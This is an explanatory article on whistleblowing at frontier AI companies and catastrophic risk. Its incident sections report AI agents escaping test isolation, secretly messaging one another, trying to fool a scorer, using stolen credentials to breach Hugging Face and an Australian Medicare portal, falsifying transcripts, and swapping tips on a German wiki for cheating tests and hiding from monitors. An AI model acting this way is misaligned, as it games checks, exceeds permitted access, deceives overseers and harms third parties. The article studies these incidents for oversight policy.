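# Whistleblowing about AI companies and catastrophic risk

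## What whistleblowing about an AI company involves

Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it. The insider is usually an employee, but can also be a former employee or a contractor. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of recipient: the employer, a government body such as the sector's regulator, and the public, which it takes to include the press and anyone else outside the company and government. A report to a company's own board is therefore whistleblowing, as is an interview with a newspaper, though the law often treats the two differently.

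Whistleblowing has drawn attention at frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of their staff believe the technology could lead to human extinction, and have information about it that regulators and the public lack. It is unclear whether they can share this information without ruining themselves, and whether sharing it would make anyone safer.

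### Objections, leaks, resignations and open letters

Much of what newspapers file under whistleblowing is something else, or only partly that.

An employee who argues against a decision is making an internal objection. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a governance researcher at OpenAI, suggested to its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company "pivot to safety" by spending more on safeguards and pushing less hard to ship new models. According to Kokotajlo, as Sherry reports in *Why OpenAI Employees Are Calling for Whistleblower Protections*, Altman claimed to agree but very little changed. Kokotajlo was disputing a strategy that Altman knew all about, and he revealed nothing hidden. In practice, the line between an objection and a report is blurred. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) asks staff to raise safety worries in ordinary discussion and to escalate those that discussion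 leaves unaddressed. An objection becomes a report roughly when the employee takes it past the people who made the decision, to somebody who can investigate or overrule them.

A leak is anonymous if its source is unnamed, whether or not it exposes wrongdoing or danger. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) relays two unnamed people's account of a staff meeting at which Altman said that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. The account was newsworthy but disclosed neither wrongdoing nor danger.

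The same article describes the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who quit in September 2026 and wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". One colleague commented in a group chat that they had all been saying this. People take such a resignation seriously because the person gives up a job to make the point. But by the newspaper's account, Coxon's message was a judgment already familiar to people in the field, which gives a regulator little to investigate.

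In an open letter, people state a shared position and usually ask for something. In the best-known example from the AI industry, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024) asked for the freedom to blow the whistle. The letter contains no secret about any particular model.

### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk from AI is the risk of mass death or comparable harm. Some statutes set a numerical threshold. California's SB 53 sets it at more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). People who study the subject usually have four routes to catastrophe in mind.

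One risk is misuse. In examples from Wilson and colleagues, a model might give a small group the expertise to make a biological weapon, or let attackers scale up cyberattacks on hospitals and reservoirs.

Another is loss of control, in which AI systems act against the wishes of the people running them, who cannot stop or reverse it. A small-scale case, well short of a catastrophe, occurred in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a testing ground. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* recounts that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development, in search of information they needed for a task. Misuse and loss of control both appear in OpenAI's safety framework, its published rules on which capabilities require which safeguards. Fortune (2025)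 lists biological weapons, help for hackers, and models that improve themselves and escape human control among the dangers OpenAI tracks under the framework.

Theft is a more indirect route. A trained model is a large file of numbers, and whoever copies the file can run it without the safeguards its developer added. Sponsors of a pending federal bill say employees could report security lapses that might let foreign entities acquire AI technology, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

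The last route is seizure of power, in which a few people use AI to take control of a state, or to govern without the soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed. Wilson and colleagues leave this route out of their survey of risks. It poses a particular problem for whistleblowing because the plotters might be the company's leaders or the government, who usually receive whistleblowers' reports.

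### Five links from knowledge to lower risk

For a disclosure to reduce any of these risks, five things have to happen.

1. The insider knows something that bears on the danger. Many employees see only their own part of the work.
2. The insider reports it. Fear of dismissal, a lawsuit or lost shares stops some people here.
3. Someone believes the report. Outsiders can easily dismiss a warning that comes without documents, on a subject few of them understand.
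4. The report reaches someone able to act, such as an executive, a board or a regulator with power over the decision.
5. The action lowers the risk. A company might delay one launch while it goes on using the same model internally, or a competitor might release an equivalent a month later.

If any step fails, the risk stays the same. Kokotajlo's 2023 appeal was an objection rather than a disclosure, but it illustrates this. He reached the head of the company, who by his account agreed with him, yet the company carried on much as before.

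Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five links holds 80 per cent of the time, given that the earlier ones have held. Then about a third of cases end in lower risk (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). If a perfect law removed all fear, so that every insider who knew something reported it, the figure would rise only to 41 per cent. Laws against retaliation mainly affect the decision to report, and the other four links need other remedies.

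The prospect of whistleblowing could lower risk even if nobody discloses anything, because managers who expect their staff to talk may behave better from the start. Wilson and colleagues count a shift towards openness among the benefits of legal protection. But the effect depends on managers believing that reports have consequences, and it would presumably fade if reports never had any.

### Why insiders matter here

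Frontier AI companies test their own models for dangerous abilities and decide how much of the results to publish. Outsiders do some of the testing, but Sayidali and colleagues point out that the company can revoke their access. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well the protective measures work and how likely various harms are. At that time, companies had only weak duties to share some of this with governments. California and the European Union have since imposed reporting rules, which *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) summarises for laboratory staff. Officials still have to interpret the companies' reports, and Wilson and colleagues write that government agencies have few people with the technical training to do so.

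Incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 show what outsiders can miss. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) notes that OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, and that it kept at least one other incident quiet for weeks, until external investigators found it. Koch is an advocate who founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises staff at AI companies. He also co-wrote Wilson and colleagues' paper and Sayidali and colleagues' article, so the three publications are not independent sources.

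Outsiders found out about these cases because the agents had accessed other people's computers, which gave the victims something to notice. A worrying test result, or a safeguard that staff know to be weak, leaves no trace outside the company, so outsiders still depend on insiders to learn about it.

### Why ordinary whistleblower law fits badly

Most whistleblower laws are designed for cases in which an employer breaks a rule. The insider identifies the rule, and a court can check whether the insider reasonably believed that someone broke it. But many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve breaking a rule. In most places, a company can legally train a model that could help a terrorist, decide for itself that its safeguards are good enough, and release the model.

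Wilson and colleagues describe how this affects American employees. Forty-four states make an exception to at-will employment when a firing violates public policy, but courts have required the whistleblower to name a specific statute that the employer violated. One workaround is to treat a broken safety promise as a deception of investors. Wilson and colleagues observe that under this approach, employees of a company that promised nothing and built something dangerous would have nothing protected to report. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who foresaw the breakout in the Hugging Face case and warned a government body. The newer Californian and European rules narrow this gap in protection, and the pending federal bill would narrow it further by covering dangers as well as violations.

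One argument for the older design is that a statute sets a public standard, while informed colleagues can disagree about what is dangerous. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in its policy, where it describes safety concerns as open to good-faith disagreement and declines to call its review of them a formal investigation. The Information reports that AI companies have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues respond that a finding of serious risk may not be a trade secret at all, and that a law can limit sensitive disclosures to the authorities. They also want the law to protect any reporter whose belief was reasonable, even if it proves wrong. That seems a fair answer to the worry about mistaken reports, but courts would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable belief about an untested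 technology.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their letter. This was within weeks of the news that OpenAI had made departing staff give up the right to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Eleven signatories were from OpenAI, seven of them former staff, and two were from Google DeepMind. TIME reported that six signed anonymously. According to the list of signatories, all six were from OpenAI, and they included every current OpenAI employee who signed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's most prominent researchers, endorsed the letter.

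The signatories made four requests. Former OpenAI employee and signatory William Saunders explained in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that each request concerns a different kind of information, starting with opinions and public facts and ending with confidential material.

Companies should not make or enforce agreements that forbid risk-related criticism, or use vested equity to punish it. OpenAI dropped its exit terms. Wilson and colleagues credit the letter, while Sayidali and colleagues credit the media coverage, which seems more likely because the story had broken in May. Google acted much later. In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain discovered that their contracts barred them from criticising the company for life, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. An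 executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who left. The company removed the lifelong element for new hires but left existing contracts unchanged.

**Anonymous reporting.** The signatories wanted a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders's example of a bad system is a phone line to a single board member who can tell who is calling. OpenAI now has an anonymous Integrity Line and says it cannot use metadata to identify the reporter. Its Compliance team runs the line and decides, with internal experts, whether to escalate a safety concern to senior leadership or a board committee. Staff may also report to outside authorities without telling the company, but these arrangements do not include the independent organisation the signatories wanted.

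Anthropic had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025, when the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) compared the companies. It has since published one, but AIWI, Koch's initiative, points out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of Anthropic's safety framework. An undated AIWI table, which may be older than Anthropic's policy, covers six developers, including Google DeepMind, and lists only OpenAI as having made its policy and system public. AIWI also warns that even published company policies generally create no enforceable right unless they expressly provide one.

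Companies should let staff raise concerns with the public and with independent experts, as long as trade secrets stay protected. Saunders complained that "confidential information" can mean anything unpublished, including an internal remark that reveals nothing about how a model works. OpenAI's policy still lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including media leaks, as misconduct.

A dispute in October 2026 concerned this boundary. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom, Tomek Korbak, said the reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI attributed the dismissals to violations of clear policies on sensitive information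 and denied any link to safety concerns. The statement gives no details of the violations, so readers cannot use it to judge between the two accounts.

**Going public as a last resort.** The signatories accepted that staff should first try an adequate anonymous process, once one exists. They asked companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about a risk after that process fails. Saunders imagines an employee who waits out a 30-day deadline, hears nothing, and speaks to a reporter while revealing as little as possible. OpenAI's policy contains no such general promise. The closest provision is an appendix for staff in the European Union, which restates the law there. That law may protect public disclosure if a report has not led to appropriate action in time, if there is imminent or manifest danger, or if reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or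 the loss of evidence.

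## What employees can and cannot see

Few people at a frontier AI company know everything that bears on a danger, and some dangers escape everyone.

### Who holds which facts

Evaluation staff test models for dangerous abilities, often with safeguards off to see the most a model can do. They know the results before anyone outside the company does. Training engineers can watch how a model behaves as it learns, including the shortcuts it takes to earn a reward. Security staff see alerts and break-ins, and would probably be the first to learn that someone had copied a model. Lawyers know what the company has promised and whom it must notify after an incident, though professional duties limit what they can repeat. Executives know why a launch went ahead despite objections.

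Directors mostly depend on what others report to them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of safety leaders, assesses models and safeguards and advises the company's leadership. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. OpenAI describes both bodies in its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

Some decisions look dangerous only to someone who knows several separate facts. An evaluator might know that a model is good at breaking into computers, and a security engineer might know that the test environment has a vulnerability. Unless they talk to each other, neither has much to report.

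Companies also deliberately restrict which information people can see. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the internal designs of OpenAI's models are among its most closely guarded secrets. Anthropic has promised METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its own employees not to share model designs with them because of the risk of leaks. The companies have a commercial reason for this secrecy, since a rival could copy a good design. But the restrictions can fail. Jasmine Wang, a former OpenAI safety researcher, says she could still open an executive's email nearly a year after asking the company to remove her access.

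### When the danger is no secret

Much of what alarms insiders is already public. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that it is handing a growing share of AI development to AI, and that the trend could end in a system that designs its own successor. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace. An employee who told a regulator that these companies were automating their own research, and might lose control of it, would be repeating what the companies' leaders had already said.

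In November 2026, METR published a study based on access to Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks why many readers were shocked, when people with inside information had been saying loudly that the situation was grim.

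The general warnings persuaded fewer people than one set of measurements did. So even when everyone has heard of a danger, an insider can still contribute by supplying figures. But companies guard figures much more closely than opinions. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the company had redacted a lot of METR's report. He argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That argument is serious, even if it also suits Anthropic commercially, because publishing evidence of this danger could increase it.

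### Disagreement among informed people

People with good access to the evidence still interpret it differently. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who has since joined METR, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. Anthropic estimated a factor of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's study, which gave a central figure of about 2 and a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

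Within that range, one employee could honestly report a modest acceleration and another could honestly report an emergency. A law that protects reasonable belief would cover both employees, but it would not help the official who receives their reports decide which to believe.

### Few people, easily found

The more decisive a fact is, the fewer people tend to know it. OpenAI says that only "a small number" of its staff used the research model that drove the Hugging Face attack. The Wall Street Journal describes a Slack channel where an OpenAI researcher shared a proposal to keep companies from building models whose reasoning humans can't read. The channel had about two dozen members, including the company's chief scientist.

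In groups this small, a company can quickly narrow its search for a leaker, and the detail that makes a whistleblower believable is often enough to identify them. After The Information reported in September 2026 on a secret technique in OpenAI's newest model, the company's security team called in several employees. It named Greenblatt as the suspected go-between and asked to see their private messages with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters, as do the three researchers whom OpenAI later dismissed.

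### The Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face case is different because, for a time, there was apparently nobody to identify. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the unreleased research model, could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet and other agents, but the agents shared one service, a store of software packages called Artifactory. In OpenAI's own trials, 198 of the test's 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and some tasks were probably impossible. Agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

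Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. On 8 July an agent began leaving messages for other agents in the names of folders in Artifactory. By 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. According to Greenblatt's own summary of the investigation (2026), they had a cheat for the whole test within four hours. In their written reasoning, however, they assumed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each answer, so they went on looking for a way to fool it. (OpenAI had never switched on such a check.)

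On 10 July an agent posted working Hugging Face credentials that it had found on the internet. The attack began the next day and involved about 700 agents. Agents uploaded a dataset built to make Hugging Face's servers reveal secrets, then ran commands on those servers. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. Once the agents could run commands on one machine, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrative access across several clusters of machines.

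By OpenAI's account, its staff learned of all this only after the attack had ended on 13 July. Hugging Face caught the intruder itself and announced the breach on 16 July. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face blamed an autonomous AI agent but did not know whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI's security staff to agents loose in the company's internal systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind, asked Hugging Face about them, and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

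For more than a week, it seems that no human knew OpenAI's models were attacking another company, so no employee could have reported the attack under any law. One agent described the activity as malicious and stayed out of it, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*.

### What someone could have reported earlier

Staff had seen signs of trouble well before July. The dates below come from OpenAI's report, and the last column is an inference from them.

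| Date in 2026 | What someone at OpenAI knew | What that person could have reported |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents were getting around their isolation |
| 27 June | Responders traced a scan of the internal network to ExploitGym agents, which were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. On-call staff advised that the test need not stop | OpenAI knew its isolation had failed and let the test continue |
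| 5–6 July | After Artifactory crashed, responders found that an intruder had taken administrator-level control of it | A serious compromise, days before OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July |
| 8–18 July | Nothing about Hugging Face beyond the public news of 16 July | Nothing about who was behind the attack |
| 19 July | Agents had broken into more of OpenAI's own systems | A new and deeper compromise |
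| 20 July | The stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | OpenAI's agents had probably attacked another company |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response.

A whistleblower's report would perhaps have had the best chance of preventing the attack on Hugging Face on 27 June, when responders understood at least part of the problem and someone had deliberately chosen to carry on. But the report would have described a test environment that was not fully contained, with no visible harm yet to anyone outside. A regulator would have heard from one employee that this was alarming and from the company that its on-call experts had looked into it. Predicting the attack from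 that would have taken unusual foresight.

Reporting inside the company looks more promising. OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had found it a week earlier. That information had not reached the people who decided to resume testing. An employee could have taken it to them by 7 July without a lawyer or journalist, as long as someone they told had the authority to keep the tests switched off.

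This account of who knew what relies on OpenAI's own statements, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded the company's investigation and response from their inquiry. The people on call that summer could confirm or contradict it, so they may still have something to disclose. OpenAI's delays in disclosing other agent incidents also lengthen the time during which only insiders know about them.

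### Automation and the number of witnesses

The agents in July were taking a test. Other AI agents now do much of the companies' research, which could leave fewer human witnesses.

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. It rates its research and development work on a scale from the research institute Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" a task when it can do most of it from a general instruction while a human supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's model Claude led less than 1 per cent of the work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. AI either led or collaborated in more than 90 per cent. Anthropic says no part of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

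Anthropic designed the index, which it calls a prototype, and built it from its own records, such as Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a different starting point, 1 per cent in March. The steep rise is probably real, but the exact share is less reliable. Comparison with other companies is also difficult. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says outsiders' knowledge of this automation depends almost wholly on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

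In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether human oversight of research can keep pace with its acceleration. A post with the same title gives examples of problems people could miss, such as AI systems sabotaging safety experiments. Weaker oversight could also leave fewer potential whistleblowers. Someone who does a task sees how it was done, remembers it, and may object, while someone who supervises an agent mostly sees the instruction and the result. As agents take over more tasks, fewer people would see what happens in between, and a manager who wanted something improper done would need fewer colleagues to cooperate.

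If 20 people know of a danger and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. With five people it is 23 per cent, and with two about 10 per cent. Real colleagues influence one another, so the true figures would differ, but the chance would still be lower when fewer people knew.

The argument has a gap, however, because Anthropic's index measures the share of work that AI leads, not the number of people the company employs. If the company kept all its researchers and each supervised more agents, it would have as many potential witnesses as before, but each would have more work to keep track of.

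Anthropic's monitoring figures suggest that employees may see very little of what its AI agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at a time on its most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action in advance and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the transcripts afterwards, flagged roughly 100,000 a week, and sent about 50 of those to human reviewers. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Through this review, a person therefore reads about one in every one or two million. Supervisors see other transcripts in the course of their work, but nobody could follow everything the agents do.

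### Records in place of witnesses

One reason for optimism is that agents leave records that human colleagues do not. The July attack had no human witness, yet three outside investigators, working at OpenAI for six days, pieced it together from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' reasoning, in which they openly discussed how to deceive the scorer. OpenAI also found in old training records that the models had cheated more often as training went on, which no one had noticed at that scale during the runs. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

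According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has asked companies to build on this by logging such incidents systematically and opening the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers.

The records also have weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. The falsifications they found were obvious tests, and they could not rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors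 see, which is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts unless the two statements refer to different logs.

Future logs may also show much less of why a model did something, though they would still show what it did. The Wall Street Journal reports that in the summer of 2026 some AI company employees were discussing designs that would let models reason for longer while writing down fewer of the steps.

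A company controls its own logs. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the investigators' report, and it limited them to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they noted. Outsiders won't ask for the logs of an incident they don't know about. An employee who never saw the incident can still help by telling an investigator which records exist, how long the company keeps them, and whether anyone has ordered their deletion.

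## Which disclosures would bear on catastrophic risk

Six kinds of fact that AI companies keep secret might bear on catastrophic risk, though most of their secrets, such as prices and hiring plans, do not. The six kinds differ in who could act on them and in whether they involve illegal conduct, which matters because many whistleblower laws protect only reports of illegal conduct.

Two sets of rules answer most of the legal questions. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. According to Kodama and Chen, "large" means having annual revenue above $500 million and at least one model trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations, and each violation can cost a developer up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely resembles SB 53. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic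 and Google have signed, sets out how a company can comply with the EU's AI Act. The table is an inference from these rules, and a court might disagree with parts of it.

| Kind of fact | Illegal | Only breaks a promise | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous test results withheld or misreported | Making a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Leaving out results the company had said it would publish | Never running a test that no rule or promise requires |
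| Breach of the safety framework, or a false statement about it to a government | Both, for a large developer under SB 53 | A breach by a company too small for that duty | Loosening the framework first, then doing what it used to forbid |
| Weak security around model weights | Falling short of the practices in the framework | Breaking a security pledge made only in a blog post | Meeting the published standard when that standard is too low |
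| Concealed incidents in which AI acted without authorisation | Missing a legal reporting deadline. The AI's intrusion may also be a crime | Ignoring the company's own disclosure policy | Staying silent about an incident that fits no legal category |
| Risky internal use of unreleased models, or designs that reduce monitorability | Misreporting internal risks to California | Abandoning a pledge to keep models' reasoning readable | Most internal use and most design choices |
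| Hidden loyalties in a model, or plans to seize power with it | Plotting against a government, and perhaps fraud if the company sells the model as neutral | Contradicting published rules on how the model behaves | A hidden bias that no law or promise covers |

### Test results withheld or misreported

Evaluators might test a new model with its refusals removed and find that it can coach a novice through making a pathogen, and the company might then publish results only for the version that refuses. An insider's best evidence would be the two sets of scores, their dates, and the message in which somebody chose which set to publish. An alarming transcript alone would be weaker evidence, because the company could call it a fluke.

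The people who approve launches could delay this one or demand better safeguards. Outside evaluators could repeat the test. The Code of Practice recommends giving them at least 20 business days with a model before release, and says adequate access may include a version with minimal guardrails. If the company has not offered that version, an insider could help just by telling the evaluators it exists. The European AI Office can also ask a company for information, or for access to run its own tests.

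Authorities can punish misreporting more easily than silence, because a company that never ran a test, or made only a half-hearted attempt at one, may have said nothing false.

### Broken frameworks and false statements to governments

An official can check a claim that a company broke its own safety framework more easily than most other claims, because the framework is a written standard. The employee needs the framework's text and a record showing that the company didn't follow it, such as a launch approval dated a week before staff finished a safeguard the framework required. To show that the company made a false statement in a filing, the employee needs the filing and the internal figures behind it.

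A board could halt the launch, and California could seek a fine. The fine alone probably wouldn't deter a company. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) says annual revenue in the AI industry is often more than $5 billion, and the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.02 per cent of $5 billion. Publicity or a European regulator's attention might matter more.

A breach is also a poor measure of danger. One company might miss a paperwork deadline for a harmless model, while another releases a dangerous model under a framework too loose to violate. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warned that a whistleblower law limited to breaches of company policy would discourage companies from adopting strong policies. They wanted the law to protect reports of serious danger whether or not anyone had broken a rule. Their concern seems to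 apply to SB 53's fines as well, since a company can lower its risk of being fined by keeping its framework vague.

### Weak security around model weights

Useful evidence about the security of a model's weights (the file of numbers a thief would take) would include a list of accounts that can copy them, an audit that found problems nobody has fixed, or a log of a large unexplained transfer. The company's security chief or board could cut the number of people with access. A government's intelligence services might know who is trying to steal the weights, and could tell the company what to defend against.

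The Code of Practice sets a modest legal minimum, under which signatories must at least plan to defend against insiders, including a model that copies itself out of the company's systems, and against outside attackers who don't work for a state. The minimum does not mention foreign intelligence services, which are probably the most capable thieves. Signatories must report the theft of weights within five days, whereas SB 53 counts unauthorised access to weights as an incident only once it has led to death or injury.

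A disclosure about a security weakness has to come early, because nobody can recall a file after a thief has copied it. It also has to go to the right person, because a newspaper article describing the weakness in detail would help thieves find it.

### Concealed incidents and the Medicare breach

An AI system that breaks into a computer without authorisation leaves evidence in the company's records of the system's actions, in the victim's logs, and in emails that show when staff found out. A disclosure can help the victim fix the vulnerability and can show regulators how such systems behave outside the company's published tests. The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 is the best-documented example of the harm a delay can cause.

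Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. It describes an internal test in which OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Australia, it found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal files, listed others, and created a small test file.

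The Medicare portal that an OpenAI agent breached held aggregate statistics, not patient records. Even so, Jose and Thomas (2026) report in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'* that this may be the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website, and that the government's own systems had failed to detect it.

OpenAI discovered on 11 August that its AI agent had gained unauthorised access to an Australian government medical statistics portal, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It found the breach while searching through old test runs. The Australian government did not know about it until OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September, 30 days later.

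If an employee had spoken up in mid-August, Services Australia might have closed the vulnerability in the portal about a month earlier. Its testers confirmed the vulnerability in mid-September, so it had apparently stayed open all summer to anyone else who found it. The operators of three other Australian systems that the agent may have affected could also have checked their logs sooner. Sam Altman did not mention the breach when he met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, on 1 September, but Marles could have asked about it if he had been warned.

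The news would also have reached officials before OpenAI unveiled its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. A report to either member would have answered their question.

How much any of this bears on catastrophe is less clear. No one was hurt, and fixing one statistics portal makes no difference to the chance of mass death. The incident matters more as evidence about the models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test, which may explain their behaviour. That explanation doesn't apply to the agent in the Medicare case, which was looking up health spending.

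The recipient mattered almost as much as the date. OpenAI wrote to a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and nine days passed before the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard of it. An employee who had written to the same address in August might have faced the same delay.

ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes OpenAI as saying it delayed because it had been "validating and investigating the facts". A company searching billions of test runs will find false leads and has reason to check them before alarming a foreign government, but Services Australia did not need all the facts to look for a vulnerability in its server. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy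 officer, Jason Kwon, came to agree, telling an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that it was better to inform "even with partial information". He said OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and support mandatory reporting of breaches.

### The German wiki

OpenAI staff knew of another unpublished incident that summer. From May, AI agents had been using DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language wiki for programmers, as a message board. They swapped tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors, and made more than 15,000 edits. Developers had set the agents to read-only, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI responds after its AI agents went rogue*, but the wiki let anyone change its pages. When a moderator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, one agent advised the others to give backup pages names starting with "ZZZ".

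Two outside researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the messages in late August while searching the internet for signs of stray agents. Their report came out on 4 September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout* cites two people who said OpenAI officials had known for weeks. Four people said some of OpenAI's investigators wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged any investigation.

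Some staff may have known for longer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the messages stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at OpenAI probably knew by about midsummer, and possibly before the Hugging Face attack, in which agents used another shared service in the same way. The people running that test would have had good reason to want this information.

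Publication prompted volunteers to look for other sites, and within days Fortune (2026) reported that researchers had found activity on 12 more, some of it before and some after the period in the original report. A confidential report could not have achieved this, because no regulator would have known to ask those people for help.

Whether OpenAI had to tell anyone is disputed. Nolan writes that no American law required it to, and Tyler Johnston, founder of a watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. But SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a model that deceptively subverts their controls, unless a test was designed to provoke the deception. Agents that taught each other to evade monitoring might seem to qualify.

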